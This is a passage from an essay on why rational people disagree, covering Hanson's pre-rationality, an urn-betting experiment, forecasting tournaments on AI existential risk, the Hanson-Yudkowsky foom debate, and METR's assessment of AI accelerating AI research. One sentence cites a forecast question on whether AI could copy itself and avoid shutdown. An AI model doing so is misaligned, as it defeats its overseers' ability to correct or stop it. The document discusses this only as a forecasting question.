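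Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asked what people must believe about the origin of their priors if they are to keep them. If you learned that you were convinced that fleas sing only because an experimenter had altered your brain, it would seem irrational to go on believing it. In the standard models, though, everyone's prior is common knowledge, so nobody can even be uncertain about which priors people might have had. Hanson therefore added an imaginary earlier stage at which people don't yet know which priors they will get. He called their beliefs at that stage pre-priors, and he required that

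q(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

Here q is the pre-prior of person i, E is any event, and p₁ to pₙ are the priors that people receive from nature. The condition means that my prior must be what I would get by updating my pre-prior on who got which prior. Hanson called this pre-rationality. He didn't assume that people share a pre-prior.

His example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open and infinite or closed and finite. Suppose the first astronomer's prior gives an open universe a probability of 80% and the second's gives it 30%. Suppose also that the first believes nature could just as easily have swapped their priors, whatever the size of the universe. Pre-rationality requires his pre-prior to give an open universe 80% if he learns that the priors were assigned as they were, and 30% if he learns that they were swapped. But if the size of the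 universe has nothing to do with how the priors were assigned, learning the assignment can't change the probability of an open universe, so the two probabilities would have to be equal and he can't meet the requirement.

He can escape only by believing that his own prior tracks the truth, so that he would have received the more sceptical one only where an open universe really was less likely. He must also believe that he learns nothing more from the other astronomer's prior once he knows his own. The second astronomer has to believe the reverse, so the two now disagree about where their priors came from. Hanson points out that genetics supports neither of them. A sibling who will live in more hopeful circumstances is no more likely to inherit a gene for optimism, and a sister's gene tracks the truth no worse than one's own.

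Twelve years later, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he summed up what each astronomer has to believe as "my prior had special origins." A reader asked whether two witnesses' impressions of a passing car might count as priors. The reply was, "Priors don't come from experience." On that definition, Hanson's training in economics and Yudkowsky's years of thinking about AI weren't priors either. To attribute their disagreement to priors, they would have had to say they were born with different leanings about something like the speed of AI progress, and each would have had to think only his own leaning was tuned to the facts.

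### The robot and the coin

Wei Dai doubted that it was fair to demand pre-rationality. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, retells Dai's counterexample in his post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. The robot gets 2/3 and learns that the coin flip determined its belief. To be pre-rational, it would have to believe that the programmer's flip is evidence about how other coins land, which is plainly false.

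Dai also asked how someone who isn't pre-rational is supposed to become pre-rational. Hanson suggested that the robot should change its prior to whatever the condition requires. Dai answered that this changes nothing, because a robot that gives heads 2/3 thinks that coins favour heads regardless of how the programmer's flip came out. It therefore considers its own prior correct and the prior it might have had instead mistaken.

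Demski agreed with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot even though it breaks no law of probability. If two people find that they differ only because of genetic chance, it seems reasonable for them to do something like averaging their beliefs. But Demski couldn't say how this should work in general. Averaging their values doesn't seem reasonable in the same way, although the line between beliefs and values is fuzzy. And since real people have no pre-priors, it's unclear why they should follow a rule about pre-priors.

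Hanson replied that a complete method for becoming rational from any starting point was too much to ask, and that he was only offering one more constraint. Demski partly accepted this and compared the paper to John Nash's first proposal of an equilibrium in game theory, which didn't have to explain how players would reach one. But Demski thought a lasting failure to explain how anyone becomes pre-rational would still count against the idea.

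The condition can also be too strict. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI whose drunk programmer has set how optimistic it is, and a pre-rational agent as one that agrees with the versions of itself that could have had other beliefs. But some of those versions may be foolish. In an example from the discussion of Dai's post, the prizes in a lottery are kits for building an AI. Riana wins one, and her AI correctly gives any ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. Had Sally won instead, her AI would have shared her superstition that tickets in her hand are lucky, and would have given her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. It's hard to see why Riana's AI should move its estimate towards the one Sally's AI would have given.

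Hanson conceded that someone who reasonably thinks "If I'd have been programmed by a crazy person, I'd have crazy beliefs" isn't pre-rational by his definition. He said his main purpose was to show that people who aren't crazy, and who commonly believe this of each other, won't agree to disagree. This condition makes the argument easier to accept but less useful in a real dispute, where people may doubt each other's sanity.

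### Yudkowsky against modesty

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky later argued against what he called modest epistemology, roughly the view that you should defer to what experts or most other people believe and distrust your own reasons for thinking yourself an exception. A summary of his position in the discussion under *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* bears on Hanson's paper. On this summary, no argument would persuade every possible mind, and every chain of justification has to stop somewhere. So you don't give up a prior merely because you notice a bias in the process that produced it, since nobody's prior came from an entirely unbiased process. You also shouldn't automatically take the "outside view" of a belief that others find crazy, judging it by how such beliefs usually turn out. If the details of the case give you a strong reason to think you know better,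 their disbelief is only weak evidence against you.

This conflicts with Hanson's view that honest truth-seekers shouldn't knowingly disagree at all. Demski also thought it more likely that they can. But it doesn't quite reverse what Yudkowsky had accepted in 2008, because the norm he shared with Hanson applied to two rationalists, and most people who think an idea is crazy haven't shown that they reason that carefully.

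Yudkowsky's point is a good answer to anyone who would throw out every belief with an imperfect origin, but Hanson was asking for less than that. He wanted to know why you would favour your own prior over another that came about in much the same way. Replying that justification must stop somewhere doesn't help, because the other person can say it too. Even on Yudkowsky's view, you need a strong and specific reason to think that you know better. In the foom debate, his reason was largely his belief about large insights. He had tried to trace that belief to its source on his walk, but he hadn't yet managed to show it to Hanson.

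## What have experiments and the later debate shown?

Ann and Bob could blame their disagreement on different priors or on reasons that are hard to share. Researchers can rule out both in a laboratory by giving everyone the same prior and controlling what each person sees. The economists Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) did this with 48 undergraduates in *Diverging Opinions*, and some of them still disagreed.

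### Betting on urns

The students played in groups of six. In each game the experimenters selected one of four urns, all equally likely, and the students bet on whether it belonged to Group 1 or Group 2. "Mostly" here means three balls out of four:

| Urn | Coloured balls | Black and white balls | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | mostly green | mostly white | 1 |
| B | mostly red | mostly black | 1 |
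| C | mostly green | mostly black | 2 |
| D | mostly red | mostly white | 2 |

Each student first saw one coloured ball in private. This ball alone didn't help them guess the group, because each group had one mostly red urn and one mostly green one. Everyone then watched 14 more draws together. In half the games, all 14 came from the black and white balls. If most of these are black, the urn is probably B or C. A student who saw a red ball then favours B and bets on Group 1, while a student who saw a green one favours C and bets on Group 2. The shared evidence has led them to disagree, although neither has made a mistake.

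After every draw, the students could place up to nine bets on each group. Each winning bet earned ten points, but the first bet on a group cost one point, the second two, and so on, which rewarded students for betting in line with their beliefs. A student who was 65% sure of Group 2 did best with six bets on it and three on Group 1. Before the sixteenth and final round, the experimenters showed everyone the total number of bets that the six students had placed on each group.

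These totals should have ended the disagreement if the students trusted each other's reasoning. Suppose the urn is almost certainly B or C. A student who saw red gives Group 1 odds of 3:1, or 75%. If he can tell from the totals that one other student saw red and four saw green, the two reds multiply the odds by 9 and the four greens divide them by 81. The odds are then 1:9, or 10%, so he should change sides.

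Most students followed the majority, but in 16 of 144 cases a student bet against it in the last round. Such bets became more common with practice, from two in the first game to nine in the third. The majority was right in 21 of the 24 games.

Andreoni and Mylovanov estimated how much each earlier bet counted towards a student's final bets. The weight was 0.039 for a student's own bets and 0.015 for other people's, although the two should be equal among people who trust each other. About 20% of the students had favoured one group in the very first round, when they had no reason to. These students weighted their own bets at 0.074 and others' at 0.007, more than ten times as much. The rest gave their own bets about 50% more weight, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

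Andreoni and Mylovanov blame excessive scepticism about other people's skill at making decisions. Some scepticism was reasonable, since about one bettor in five had started with an error. The ten-to-one ratio may also exaggerate how much those students distrusted others. A student who placed the same lopsided bets in all sixteen rounds would show a weight of 1/15, or about 0.067, on his own bets and none on other people's. Those weights are close to the ones for students who erred early, and the sample did not exclude students who bet this way. Some of them may have ignored the totals.

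In the other half of the games, the public draws also included coloured balls, and the disagreement faded. So students used the missing information when they saw it themselves, but undervalued it when they had to infer it from other people's bets. This fits Yudkowsky's explanation well. Andreoni and Mylovanov also point to Georg Weizsäcker's review of other experiments, in which people chose after seeing others' choices and again gave their own information about twice the weight they gave other people's.

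The experiment shows that disagreement can persist even when the usual excuses for it don't apply, but it is a poor guide to how much distrust matters between experts. The students couldn't talk to each other and saw only pooled totals, so they couldn't judge any particular person. Two experts can question each other and check each other's records, which might reduce their distrust or give them better reasons for it.

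### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study much closer to the foom debate. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which it defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and two experts on AI or its risks. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts, suggested by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in the journal *Risk Analysis* (2025).

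The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Their median forecasts hardly moved:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The two sides' odds began a factor of about 330 apart and ended a factor of about 210 apart, whereas Ann and Bob were stuck at a factor of two. The small narrowing between the two sides was partly due to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

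Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outdo humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about how long it would then take AI to become far more capable than people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The two groups gave similar probabilities to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics).

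The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups based these forecasts on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. Hanson had objected to Yudkowsky's untested abstractions on much the same grounds fifteen years earlier.

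The institute didn't list distrust among the four explanations it examined, but a dispute about how much to rely on a long chain of reasoning closely resembles Ann and Bob's over how far to discount her arguments. Another finding suggests that trust mattered. For both groups, one of the most informative things to learn about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because they would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. If so, they were willing to learn from an opinion alone, as Aumann's ideal reasoners do, when it came from someone whose judgement they already respected.

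The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the study can't show how often experts fail to agree. But a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants, had already produced a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters discussed these risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group materially changed the other's views.

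*Why They Disagree* (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis from the arguments that prominent AI optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. They disagreed mostly about causes and predictions, and less about moral values. The paper also cautions that people's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced their opinions, which was Yudkowsky's point about true rejections. This caution applies to the 22 participants as well.

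### Have the forecasts settled anything?

Most of the questions the 22 participants answered won't resolve until 2030. Some questions from the 2022 tournament have already resolved, and superforecasters did worse than experts on the ones about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with results on four AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

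Later forecasts were too cautious as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, while experts had underestimated it less. Todd's own forecast, which was more optimistic than most, was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

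Across all 38 tournament questions that had resolved, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw, so the results don't show that the concerned side was also right about the danger. Faster progress hasn't convinced everyone that the risk is high, either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 2% by 2050, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction in the next few decades at 25%.

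One result from the tournament does favour Hanson's advice to move towards the other person. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so participants who stuck to their own forecasts usually lost accuracy, at least on short-term questions. It is not known whether the same is true of forecasts for 2100.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky after 2008

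Hanson and Yudkowsky debated foom again in 2011, this time in person at the trading firm Jane Street. The 2013 book includes that debate along with later essays by both men. By then each had conceded a little, though neither had changed his main position. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, and he now admitted that it might hold too little information or store it in the wrong form. Yudkowsky, who had expected AI projects to gain little from each other's improvements, noted that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques.

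In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed about what had happened but disagreed about its likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky took it as strong evidence that AI could do without the knowledge people had built up over centuries. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly.

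The 2023 retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* went through the book looking for predictions that the intervening years had tested:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or emulations of human brains? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
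| Do one project's improvements help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Better algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |
| How much does AI need human knowledge? | Little | A great deal | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |

Yudkowsky's worst miss was about what matters most for progress. He had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's, but most progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power. The retrospective concluded that Hanson had done slightly better overall, and that his preference for tested abstractions had held up well.

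This was one person's scoring, and readers disputed it. One thought the author had misread some of the current evidence. Another remarked that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting. The author also had trouble establishing what each man had predicted. Yudkowsky later recalled arguing to Hanson that general intelligence was possible because people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", but the author searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument.

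By then Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about the danger from AI than the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups did. The retrospective gives Hanson's probability of AI doom as below 1% and Yudkowsky's as above 99%, although they may not mean the same thing by doom. Neither has adopted the other's view since. In 2024 Hanson argued that near-term extinction was unlikely in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

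### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence on foom is more recent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up research at one leading developer. A small team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

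The loop that Yudkowsky described in 2008, in which AI helps to improve AI, therefore now exists. Hanson had raised diminishing returns as an objection, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has so far seen no strongly diminishing returns. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, finds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

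This is not yet foom, but Yudkowsky allowed for some years of slower work before the critical point, so a gradual start is only weak evidence against him. It doesn't refute Hanson either, because he mainly doubted that the growth would be local. The acceleration METR measured took place inside a large company with rivals and huge amounts of computing power, whereas Yudkowsky pictured a small project pulling ahead through a few deep insights. But Hanson expected growth to spread across the whole economy, and Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. The new evidence makes a fast takeoff considerably more plausible than it looked in 2008, but it is much less informative about whether the takeoff would be local.

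METR's assessment tested how people treat an opinion when they can't see the evidence behind it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders had to decide how far to trust METR's reading of it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, trusted it a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model-based forecast. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they name METR's report as the biggest reason. Others were not persuaded, and Mowshowitz (2026) devotes a section of *Quickly, There's No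 Time* to the many sceptics.

### Who read the essay?

People were still scoring the foom debate's predictions fifteen years later, and Yudkowsky was still citing the debate in arguments about new AI systems. "The Mechanics of Disagreement" has received much less attention, even though the book that collects the debate also reprints this essay. The retrospective on that book doesn't discuss it. Andreoni and Mylovanov, whose experiment comes closest to testing the essay's explanation, cite Aumann, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis but not Yudkowsky.

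LessWrong reposted the essay in 2012, as part of a series that revisited Yudkowsky's old posts one at a time. The thread drew very little discussion. One reader suggested analysing a recent argument and asked for volunteers, but nobody in the thread came forward.
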